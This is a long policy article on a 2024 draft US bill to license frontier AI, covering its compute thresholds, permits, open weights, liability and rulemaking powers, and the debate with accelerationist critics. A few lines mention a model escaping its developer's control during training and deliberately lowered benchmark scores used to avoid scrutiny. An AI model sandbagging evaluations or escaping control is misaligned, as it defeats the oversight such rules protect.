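# The Alliance for the Future and the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act

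## The two groups and the publication of the bill in April 2024

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a draft US federal law that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, released on 9 April 2024. It would have required companies to get government permits to build and release the most capable AI systems. CAIP's staff feared that such systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and wanted Congress to act before one occurred. No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill when CAIP released it.

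The Alliance for the Future (AFTF), founded in the same city early that year, opposed both AI licensing and the movement CAIP belonged to. Its founders are accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and think most restrictions aimed specifically at AI do harm.

CAIP called its text model legislation, meaning a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or borrow from. The draft dealt with frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Capability is hard to measure before a system exists, so the drafters started from the amount of computing used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The lowest threshold in the draft was 10^24 FLOP. Much of the dispute also concerned open weights. A trained model consists largely of learned numbers called weights, and a developer who publishes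 them lets anyone run or alter the model.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers. Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director, recalled in a May 2025 fundraising appeal that none of them had any political experience. Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, presented the group to the public that August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023), which described its aim as giving the US government a "stop button for AI". CAIP had already proposed a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and apply strict liability (legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness). The core of RAAIA therefore predates the bill's launch by at least seven months.

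The case for the stop button was that governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and could do so only if they had secured computing resources, understood the risks and were ready to shut projects down. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* also contrasted CAIP with organisations that were building up ideas and influence for later use. CAIP planned to draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction.

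Critics objected to how many models the early version of the bill would cover. Larsen replied that its threshold was just above Llama 2, then the best open-weight model. Regulating weaker models seemed pointless to him because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2, but he thought stronger models might plausibly be developed into something dangerous. He acknowledged that the threshold could rise by the time a law passed.

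Most of the founding volunteers left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. For most of its first year, CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, stayed responsible for the bill while also managing the staff and, until October 2024, writing the grant applications. He is a lawyer who had brought product safety cases and later helped homeless shelters cope with federal regulations, which he said taught him why red tape does harm.

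### The Alliance for the Future

AFTF's exact founding date is uncertain, but CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), a podcast episode of 18 March, introduced Chau as having "recently established" it. Chau, the first executive director, had a background in pure mathematics, had worked as a machine learning engineer and wrote the newsletter From the New World. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* lists Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, as chairman. The board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the online movement effective accelerationism and head of the AI hardware company Extropic, and Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America.

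In its manifesto, published in Chau's newsletter, the Alliance for the Future said its purpose was to oppose "the escalating panic around AI" and inform lawmakers and the media of the technology's benefits. The founders objected to new agencies and licensing schemes in general, arguing that established companies use them to lock out competitors. They proposed instead to punish harmful acts, such as fraud or identity theft, whatever tool was used. They also wanted government to fund open-source AI. The manifesto does not mention CAIP or its bill, but the bill's permit system, run by a new agency, was the kind of law its signatories had organised to stop.

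No post about RAAIA by Chau, Metzger or AFTF can now be found, but their writing on related subjects survives. AFTF attacked a federal report on AI accountability for threatening developers with new costs without explaining how those costs would serve the report's goals. In an older post on From the New World, Chau interpreted a research paper on regulating frontier AI as a programme of authoritarian control. He considered the programme unconstitutional but warned readers not to take comfort in that, because he did not expect the Constitution to stop its backers from trying.

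Chau's campaign against California's SB 1047, a month or two after the launch, is the closest guide to what AFTF would have thought of RAAIA. The co-sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety, a different organisation from CAIP. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* called for the bill's defeat on the grounds that it would entrench large companies over startups, single out open source and hand power to unelected regulators. SB 1047 applied to models trained with 10^26 FLOP, or to models that performed as well. CAIP's draft imposed duties starting at a hundredth of that figure and also included a permit system. AFTF would very likely have objected to CAIP's draft at least as strongly, though that is an inference from its other positions.

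AFTF has outlasted the dispute and now lists Chau among its alumni. In 2026, its *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* welcomed President Trump's plan for a single national policy instead of fifty state ones.

### The draft and its launch

RAAIA would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential nominee confirmed by the Senate. The fullest public reading of the text from that week is *RTFB* (Zvi 2024), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours regulating frontier AI. By his account, the draft had four tiers of concern. Developers of systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would at first have had no obligations. Developers in the second tier would have had to test their systems every month, and those in the third would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The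 Administration would have had a year to define the top tier. The draft also provided for tracking high-performance AI chips, strict civil liability, prison terms for knowing violations, whistleblower protection, and emergency powers to halt AI projects.

The draft seems to have been public for four weeks before its opponents noticed it. CAIP linked to it on a page dated 11 March 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). On that page, CAIP matched the draft to "Line of Effort 4" in the action plan of Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories for a 284-page report. CAIP praised the report and said it was proud to be working alongside Gladstone, but that it did not agree with every suggestion in the report.

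The public launch followed on 9 April. In the Center for AI Policy's press release, *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully" and that the government had to be ready to step in quickly during an emergency. The same day, CAIP put up a new page for the bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), with a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. The passage on Gladstone no longer appeared. CAIP still invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text.

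Politico Pro, a subscription news service for people who work in policy, covered the launch that day. It reported that the draft had no congressional sponsors, that CAIP had registered its first lobbyist in December, and that Green-Lowe counted around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the proposal and four briefings for congressional staff.

### The exchange of 9 and 10 April

The first hostile posts appeared on X within hours. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, responded to CAIP's announcement on 9 April. He called the draft the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read and reproduced part of its section on rulemaking. On the same day, Neeraj Agrawal complained that an AI safety group wanted "criminal liability for developers of open source models". FXStreet (2024) later reproduced his post as a sign of alarm in the cryptocurrency world.

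Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also posted about the announcement, writing that "these AI folks are pretty new to policy" and calling the proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Zvi learned of the bill through Duffield. In reply, he guessed that the author must work for Cato or the libertarian magazine Reason, and complained that such critics "cry wolf all the time," so readers can't tell a bad bill from a very bad one.

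Matt Mittelsteadt and Jeremiah Johnson had also criticized the draft by the time Zvi finished reading. Mittelsteadt objected to the severability clause, which sets out what should survive if judges strike down part of the law. Zvi had skipped that clause as boilerplate and went back to it because of Mittelsteadt's post. Johnson dismissed the whole draft as inept. Zvi did not record when Duffield, Mittelsteadt and Johnson posted, so the order of their posts is unknown.

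Zvi also asked on X for others to read the bill, and one person, Jules Robins, did. He welcomed it, and his worries were the opposite of everyone else's. He thought the law would fail unless top officials embraced its spirit, and he pointed out that developers might learn to train a frontier model across many scattered computers, which a system for tracking specialised hardware would miss.

On 10 April Zvi published *RTFB*, his reading of the bill, in which he answered its critics one by one. He fully conceded one point to Chilson, about a provision on rules that Congress had already rejected, and defended the severability clause against Mittelsteadt. He quoted CAIP's press release but no reply from its staff to any of the critics. When the piece was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter, who admitted to not having read the bill, complained that its drafters seemed to think America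 was the only country with real computers.

FXStreet credited Marc Ross, CAIP's communications director, with a LinkedIn paragraph from that week saying that the bill would clamp down on open-source models and grant the White House sweeping emergency powers. Those were the terms the bill's opponents used. The paragraph describes CAIP from the outside, as a new group lobbying for tight rules that had released a bill "this morning". It reads like a news item that Ross passed on, so it is poor evidence of how CAIP presented the bill.

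### Was the draft competent, and was the launch wise?

Johnson said, in Zvi's paraphrase, that the draft showed abject incompetence and would only set back the cause of regulation. Zvi suspected this was a tactic, arguing that declaring an opponent finished can help make it true if enough people believe it. To check his own judgment, he gave the bill to an acquaintance who worked on political causes unrelated to AI and had a record of quietly getting things done, without sharing his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and well thought out, "a very good v1", but objected mainly to creating a new agency, since an existing one would already have the staff, logistics and enforcement experience.

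That is one anonymous reader whom Zvi picked, so this is weak evidence, though it is still more of a test than anyone else in the exchange ran. The text partly supports each side. It is a full statute with permit procedures, appeals and penalties, which is well beyond what an inept group would produce, but it also contains errors. One clause refers to emergency powers "granted by Section 11", whereas in Zvi's walk-through section 11 covers appeals and section 16 covers emergency powers. Zvi also found the subsection numbering confused in the part on permits, and he advised renaming the human officials whom the draft calls "AI Judges". An editor could fix all of this in an afternoon. The errors suggest that nobody proofread the draft closely before it went to Congress and the press, which fits Green-Lowe's account of an overstretched staff.

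The dispute over tactics was about the bill's lack of sponsors in Congress. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post, was written on the day of the launch by a pseudonymous user who sympathised with CAIP's cause. The user feared that promoting a bill nobody in Congress supported would make the whole field of AI governance look bad. It might also shrink the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable, which the launch was meant to widen. The user still called the launch "a high-integrity action". Chilson hoped for that backlash and wrote that the bill should slam the window shut. Robins hoped the bill would at least move the window, and Zvi thought the chances of a similar law had gone up.

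Green-Lowe later defended CAIP's decision not to wait for a sponsor. He argued that warnings from figures such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but the safety movement wasted the moment because it had no concrete policy to offer. CAIP wanted to have a finished text, and staffers who already knew it, before the next scare. He called the bill a proof of concept and compared it with what senators had produced by themselves. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a one-page framework but never turned it into a bill. A group around Mitt Romney took until December 2024 to turn two pages into legislation, which covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

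The bill had no sponsor in April 2024, which was not a failure if the aim was to have a plan ready in advance. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an attack on the bill from the middle of 2024, noted that it still had no sponsor.

There is less evidence of the feared backlash. Congressional offices plainly kept meeting with CAIP after the launch. CAIP had held about 80 meetings on the bill by then, and Green-Lowe reported a total of 406 by May 2025, though his figure covers all of CAIP's congressional work and so isn't directly comparable. He conceded that even unwelcome groups can get a meeting or two, and pointed instead to three offices that had accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills. He would not name the offices, and none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe ran CAIP, and his account was also an appeal for money. It supports the claim that the launch did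 not shut CAIP out of Congress, but gives no evidence that any legislator took up RAAIA itself.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy released a successor bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which Green-Lowe described as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The change was a partial concession to the complaint about building a new agency from scratch, though the plan still included a small new government office.

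By then the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was running out of money. Green-Lowe wrote that its reputation among funders of AI safety work had "quietly plummeted" and that its funding had dropped by more than half in 2025. CAIP has since ceased most of its operations, keeping only a network for young advocates and a service that reviews draft legislation. The bill's launch does not explain this decline well, because through 2024, with the bill already public, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe's difficulty was finding people to hire. The funders who turned him down in 2025 gave him no specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some told him they no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safe.

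## Permits, open model weights and liability

RAAIA's tiers were meant to track how dangerous a system might be. According to Zvi's walk-through of the definitions, a system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP was low-concern and carried no duties. At 10^24 FLOP or above, a system was at least medium-concern, meaning it had a small chance of gaining a capability that could pose a major security risk, such as speeding up the development of biological weapons. A high-concern system either already had such a capability or was at or very near the frontier of AI development. Because of the frontier condition, the leading models of any year would have needed permits even if no test had found them dangerous.

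### The 10^24 FLOP threshold

Before training a medium-concern system, a developer would have had to register a plan with the Administration. The plan would have stated who was training the system, where and why, and the maximum computing power it would use. It would also have included the system's final benchmark scores, which Zvi found strange to ask for before training. The developer would then have had to test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have had to stop training and report the result, and the system would have become high-concern.

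A common rule of thumb shows which models this would have covered. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out the correction. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 3 nine days after CAIP launched the bill, and said the training data came to more than 15 trillion tokens. The two sizes work out as follows:

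- 8 billion parameters: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller Llama 3 model falls just under the threshold, and the larger one is six times over it. The draft exempted existing systems, so the permit rules would not have applied to either model. A later model of the larger size would have needed a registered plan and monthly tests. It would have needed a permit only if it reached 80% on a benchmark or came close to the frontier.

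CAIP set its thresholds low because Larsen wanted the licensing authority to have legal power over "any model that could be catastrophically risky". In the 2023 version, the threshold was a score just above Llama 2's 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Zvi supported most of the 2024 draft but thought its threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low.

Legislators in the European Union and New York set higher thresholds than CAIP proposed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million, according to BillTrack50's summary (2025). A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses CAIP's compute threshold at about 11 billion parameters, the EU's at about 110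 billion and New York's at about 1.1 trillion.

By 2026 the original threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have been badly out of date. Frontier training runs now take about 10^26 operations, a hundred times CAIP's figure, and a model with 11 billion parameters can run on a good home computer. The Administration would have been collecting monthly reports on many models that nobody considers dangerous. The draft said that the threshold applied only "initially", so the agency could have raised it. But a threshold that rises with the frontier could miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A model that was worrying at 10^26 FLOP may later be possible at 10^25. That is a reason to combine a computing threshold with tests of capability, as the draft did, although a fixed pass mark of 80% also goes out of date as models improve.

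The draft left the Administration to define its top category, extremely high-concern systems, and gave it 30 months to write rules for deploying them. The rules had to consider factors such as whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was aligned (that it would reliably do what its developers intended). Zvi thought that no system powerful enough to belong in the category could meet such conditions with present methods, so the category amounted to a ban, and Congress would have left the agency to set its threshold.

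### The four permits

The permits for a high-concern system's hardware, training, weights and deployment were all narrow. The hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and a substantial expansion required a new application. The training permit covered one system with the features its developer had declared in advance. It was unclear what counted as a feature. When Zvi asked Google's AI model Gemini to interpret the clause, its answer suggested that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count. The deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and a big change to either required a new application.

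Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues had already discussed licensing AI before release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Chau attacked as authoritarian. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. A licence to deploy would resemble the rules for drugs or aircraft. They said this might not be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm, and that a licence to develop could be a useful complement. A check just before release comes too late if someone has already stolen the model or it has escaped its developer's control during training. CAIP's draft took that reasoning further by licensing the machines and the stored weights too.

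Officials would have scored each application against criteria that the Administration would have had to update at least once a year. For training, the criteria included the developer's limits on the system's intended capabilities, its theory of how those capabilities would develop, and its plan for halting if the theory proved wrong. For deployment, they included evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", a way to trace its use, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. The Administration could also have required outside audits, tests that tried to break into the developer's systems, or liability insurance.

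The draft did not specify how many points an applicant needed. Zvi liked most of the criteria but disliked the scoring, because a company could spend a fortune on a system without knowing what would get it approved. He wanted more of the criteria to be plain requirements. He also worried about giving applicants credit for their "reputation", because an agency could use this to shut out newcomers or punish someone it disliked, and he gave Elon Musk as an example. But he could see why the draft allowed discretion. A company determined to get around a fixed checklist will usually find a way, and a checklist strict enough to stop it would be harsher on everyone else.

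Specialised systems could use a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The listed examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. On Zvi's reading, both men overstated their case. A weather model below 10^24 FLOP had no duties, and a larger one that would otherwise have needed a permit could use the short form, which was a light burden but not an exemption.

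Jules Robins thought the treatment of specialised systems was too lenient, because a developer might train a powerful system for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, and the system might learn a lot about the world in general.

Three officials, drawn at random from a pool of "AI Judges", would have decided each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The draft allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet this deadline. A refused applicant could go to an appeal board, which could consider the matter afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants repeated chances on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas here the worse mistake would be approving a dangerous model. Robins, however, noticed that a second official in the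 agency would also have had legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough.

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) wanted no permits at all. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), submitted to the Trump administration, called "permissionless" development the key to the country's economy and security. The Act's permit system, with 60-day reviews and a new application for every substantial change, is close to the opposite.

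### Did the draft ban open weights?

The Responsible Advanced AI Act would not have required a permit to publish the weights of most models. Anyone could have published the weights of a low-concern system without telling the government, and a medium-concern system required only registration and testing. The Act also exempted research and open-source projects from application fees. The dispute over open weights is about high-concern systems.

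Section 8(k) of the draft told officials to weigh the benefits of open, collaborative development fairly against the danger that nobody could withdraw a published model later found to be harmful. It also forbade automatic decisions, so an official could not refuse an application only because the model's weights would be public.

Zvi thought the section was almost meaningless. Once the weights are public, the developer can't trace who uses the model, keep it out of particular countries, prevent risky modifications or shut it down. Users can also retrain the model to remove any alignment it had. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment. He thought a truly dangerous open model would fail any reasonable set of criteria, so he did not consider this a flaw. He would have preferred the draft to explicitly ban publishing the weights of high-concern models.

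Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked with Chau on a rival bill, accepts the technical part of this argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he listed the safety tasks of frontier developers and noted that developers of open models cannot guarantee some of them, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. So the disagreement is more about whether the models are dangerous enough for this to matter than about what open weights make possible.

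In Reason, Chilson charged more specifically that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, citing the exemption from fees and the instruction to treat open approaches fairly. Neither point answers the charge, since a project can pay no fee and still have to track its users. But Chilson was wrong to imply that the rule covered every open-source project. The phrase may have come from section 8(k). Zvi wrote in his summary that, after the part on fairness, this section was mostly about whether a supposedly open system might be acceptable if it were not really open. A system that screened its users would fit that description. If that is the source, screening could help an application for a high-concern model, but the draft did not require it of open-source developers in general.

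In practice, the draft would probably have banned the open release of high-concern models, though that depends on how officials would have applied it. The draft did not specify a pass mark, and an Administration that valued open models could have given heavy weight to their benefits. CAIP described the draft as fair to open source, which is accurate about the text but misleading about its likely effect.

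The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, proposed a slower approach to open weights. The government would collect evidence on what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones, compare it with set thresholds, and only then decide whether to restrict anything. This avoids restricting harmless models, but a published model can't be recalled, so evidence that arrives after publication can only help with later models. Zvi was still making the same argument against critics of later bills in 2026, when he wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both let anyone publish any open model whatever happens and prevent catastrophes.

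### Prior restraint

Will Duffield objected that the permit system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. His post did not spell out the argument, but presumably it is that if computer code is speech, a developer who needs official approval before publishing a model needs a licence to speak, and the First Amendment protects most strongly against such licences. In his older post on From the New World, Chau assumed that the Constitution protects code.

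The case usually cited on whether software is protected speech is Bernstein v. US Department of State. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In 1996 a federal district court in California agreed with him that software could be protected speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, the machine-readable version, and did not extend the protection to object code. The litigation ended before the Supreme Court could rule, so Bernstein binds no other court, and later judges have asked to what extent a given piece of software is expressive rather than functional.

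In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) applied this history to AI and concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights resemble object code more than source code, since a machine uses them and no human can read an idea in them. Even if judges treated a model as speech, Mark and Scher expected approval rules to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", which courts accept when the procedure protects applicants well enough. They were much less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret, because that would be a classic prior restraint, which is legal only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their analysis is far more detailed than Duffield's, but it is a favorable reading of approval rules. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

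RAAIA would have had some trouble with the procedural test. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed period, that the courts must then rule promptly, and that the censor bears the burden of proof. Its 60-day deadline and route to the courts would have helped RAAIA, but the draft also said the agency might miss the deadline. Judges have long distrusted licensing schemes that let officials refuse for reasons of their own, so the score for "reputation" is an obvious target. Duffield's "abjectly unconstitutional" was much too strong for the draft as a whole, especially for the hardware permit, since buying a cluster of chips isn't speech. But a developer refused permission to publish weights because of a vague score would have had a serious case.

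### Liability and prison terms

The draft also imposed strict liability for harm caused by AI, with an exception for good-faith errors. Liability was joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Both private citizens and the government could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Zvi supported the principle but thought almost every term was as strict as it could reasonably be.

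The Center for AI Policy wanted liability mainly to improve companies' incentives, which Green-Lowe had pointed to as a weakness at the launch. A company that keeps the profits from a risky release while others bear most of the losses will take too many risks, and strict liability moves some of those losses back to the company. But a company can pay only up to its own value plus its insurance, so no lawsuit could make a developer pay for an accident that killed millions. This limit is the best reason for having permits in addition to liability, and it explains why the draft let the Administration require insurance.

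People who knowingly broke the rules faced prison terms of 10 to 25 years. The felonies included training a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly violating a permit's conditions, lying on an application and ignoring an emergency order. Lesser offences carried six months to a year, plus fines. They included using or improving a frontier model without a permit and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. Zvi pointed out that this created a bad incentive, because someone who never applied for a permit committed a misdemeanour, while someone who applied, was turned down and went ahead committed a felony. He also thought that faking a benchmark score should be a felony. Robins considered some of the penalties too light.

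Neeraj Agrawal complained that the draft made open-source developers criminally liable. This was true of developers who worked on high-concern models without permission, but not of those who published smaller models.

### The rival bill from Chau, Ball and Lindberg

During the fight over California's SB 1047, Chau explained on From the New World a federal bill that he, Dean Ball and the lawyer Van Lindberg had drafted to stop states from passing similar laws. Alliance for the Future's *Policy Brief* calls it the BALANCE AI Act. The bill did not respond to RAAIA directly, but it shows what AFTF wanted in place of developer liability.

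Chau's bill would create a rebuttable presumption that the user is responsible when someone misuses a model. If a criminal used a model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would sue the criminal. The developer would share or take over the responsibility only if the criminal could show that the harm came from a failure of the model. Under RAAIA, the hospital could have sued the developer of a covered model directly, without proving carelessness. Chau's bill would leave states free to pass their own laws against misuses such as fraud and deepfakes. It would also treat what a person makes with AI as that person's own speech.

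The presumption makes sense in ordinary cases. A word processor's maker isn't liable for a forged letter, and developers who had to pay for every misuse would either restrict their models heavily or stop publishing weights. It works less well when the user has no money or can't be found, which is likely after a serious cyberattack. It also offers little guidance on harm that no user intended. From the New World conceded part of this in 2024, noting that agents, models that take actions for people, would raise quite different liability questions from a chatbot like ChatGPT. Agents are now in everyday use, which has turned this side issue into a large part of the problem.

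### CAIP's revision of 2025

CAIP rewrote its proposal as the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA). The new version would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and makers of narrow systems with limited uses. Other developers would need independent auditors to certify a frontier system's safeguards before they could get a permit to deploy it. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. In CAIP's announcement, Green-Lowe described this as "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems".

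The new exemption addressed the complaint about small developers much better than a higher FLOP threshold would have. A startup or university could train a model far above 10^24 FLOP and still be exempt. The exemption did less for open weights, since a large company such as Meta could spend $1 billion on training and would then need an audit for a model it planned to give away. Private auditors also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, and the federal review was the safeguard against that. On liability, CAIP promised a "standard of care" in the announcement. This term from negligence law suggests that CAIP had softened its position, though it does not rule out strict liability.

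On its web page about the bill, CAIP described the contents as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It did not present the revision as a retreat. It was also willing to go uncredited in any bill that borrowed from the text.

Several proposals of 2026 resemble the revision more than the original. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes a federal proposal that has tiers of duties and relies on independent verifiers. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the government within 72 hours, and developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. AI companies disagree about whether government should be able to stop a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),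 Anthropic proposed tests modelled on aviation, with a government power to block or reverse deployments that fail, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything.

Without a licensing law in place, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access for a time. In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the government's supposedly voluntary testing framework had become "de facto licensing". CAIP's draft would also have given officials wide discretion, but applicants would at least have had published criteria, a 60-day target for a decision and a right of appeal.

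## The powers given to the new agency and the President

The Administration would have set the criteria for RAAIA's permits through its own rules, which section 6 of the draft made unusually quick to issue and hard to overturn. In a post on 9 April, Neil Chilson accused CAIP of using section 6 to get around Congress and the courts. Zvi had relied on Gemini's summary of sections 5 and 6, which described a balance between flexibility and congressional review. He examined section 6 himself only after seeing Chilson's post.

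### Rulemaking and Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a federal agency must send each new rule to Congress. A major rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, cannot take effect for 60 days. Congress can cancel a rule with a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

RAAIA would have let the Administrator skip the wait by notifying Congress in writing that a major security risk required doing so. Congress could still have cancelled the rule afterwards, so Chilson overstated the provision's effect when he wrote in Reason that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act.

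Zvi thought this power was reasonable, and it has more precedent in existing law than he realised. The President can already waive the wait by executive order in an emergency or for national security, and an agency can waive it for "good cause" when public consultation would be impractical. The bill's main change was to give the President's power to an appointee. The delay can matter. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its model Mythos in April 2026, and without a waiver, a major rule issued that day would not have taken effect until June. Zvi also believed that courts could review the Administrator's finding of a major security risk. That is doubtful, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it. A company would have had to challenge the rule itself.

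Chilson's criticism was stronger on what happens after Congress cancels a rule. Normally, an agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. Under the draft, changing one material threshold or consequence by 20% would have been enough to make it a different rule. If Congress had rejected a rule requiring permits above 10^25 FLOP, the Administration could have reissued it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, or kept the threshold and raised a $100,000 fine to $120,000. The larger Llama 3 model took almost nine times as much computing as the smaller one, so moving a threshold by 20% would exempt very few models.

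Zvi called this "clearly shenanigans", especially since the Administrator could also have put the replacement into force immediately, and he wanted the clause removed. He suggested that agencies flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could either send it back or accept it the second time. The drafters were right that two similar-looking rules can have very different effects in a fast-moving field, but that is a reason to compare the rules' effects, which a fixed percentage does not do. The draft also cited section 802(b)(2) of the relevant title, which defines a date, instead of section 801(b)(2), which contains the ban on reissuing rules.

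The 20% clause would have mattered less often than it seems, and would mainly have helped a later President who wanted to bring back a cancelled rule. Presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so most cancellations come just after the White House changes parties.

### Rulemaking and the courts

Judges normally set aside a federal rule if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider the relevant evidence and explain its choice, whether it is making a rule or repealing one.

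RAAIA would have protected any rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A court could have weakened or overturned such a rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. US courts require the same demanding standard of proof before they end a parent's rights over a child. If the Administration had lowered the benchmark score that triggers a permit from 80% to 60%, a developer could ordinarily have won by showing that officials had ignored important evidence. Under the draft, unless the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority, the developer would have had to prove that going back to 80% posed no major security risk.

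Zvi disliked the clause but found it tolerable because it covered only stricter rules and left two ways to challenge them. His first instinct was that a judge would laugh at it, though Gemini's answer was that courts would comply. The part about authority is more likely to fail, because whether an agency has exceeded its powers is a question of law, and standards of proof apply to facts.

Chilson also objected to what he called a one-way ratchet, since the Administrator could tighten rules easily but would have had trouble loosening them. The yearly review of the thresholds for high-concern systems also favored tightening, because the Administrator had to fix inadequate thresholds. Zvi wanted an equal duty to fix those that were no longer necessary. Federal law already has a ratchet for household appliances, whose efficiency standards the Energy Department may not weaken. Americans for Responsible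 Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed one for AI in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), under which safety standards could never fall below a level already set. Chilson's objection is still strong, because a computing threshold can become too strict over time, as RAAIA's soon did, whereas a refrigerator that meets an old standard doesn't become safer as it ages.

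His article in Reason further addressed the agency's independence, noting that the Administration would have been funded by its own fines and fees and that its employees could have been prosecuted for deliberately refusing to perform their duties under the Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in May 2024, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that funding an agency outside the yearly budget is legal. Relying on fines is harder to defend because it gives officials a reason to impose them. The threat of prosecution might have stopped a later administration from quietly abandoning the law, but it could also have made staff afraid to use their judgment.

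### The major questions clause

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general power over pollution to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. RAAIA included a clause meant to give that permission in advance. It declared that Congress intended to delegate authority to address the major security risks of advanced AI using all the methods in the Act, and it directed courts to interpret the Act broadly.

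One of Zvi's readers interpreted the clause as Congress confirming that it intended the power to be that broad. Zvi expected the wording to bother people and thought it should, but he did not believe Congress could keep up with AI by passing a new law for each threat.

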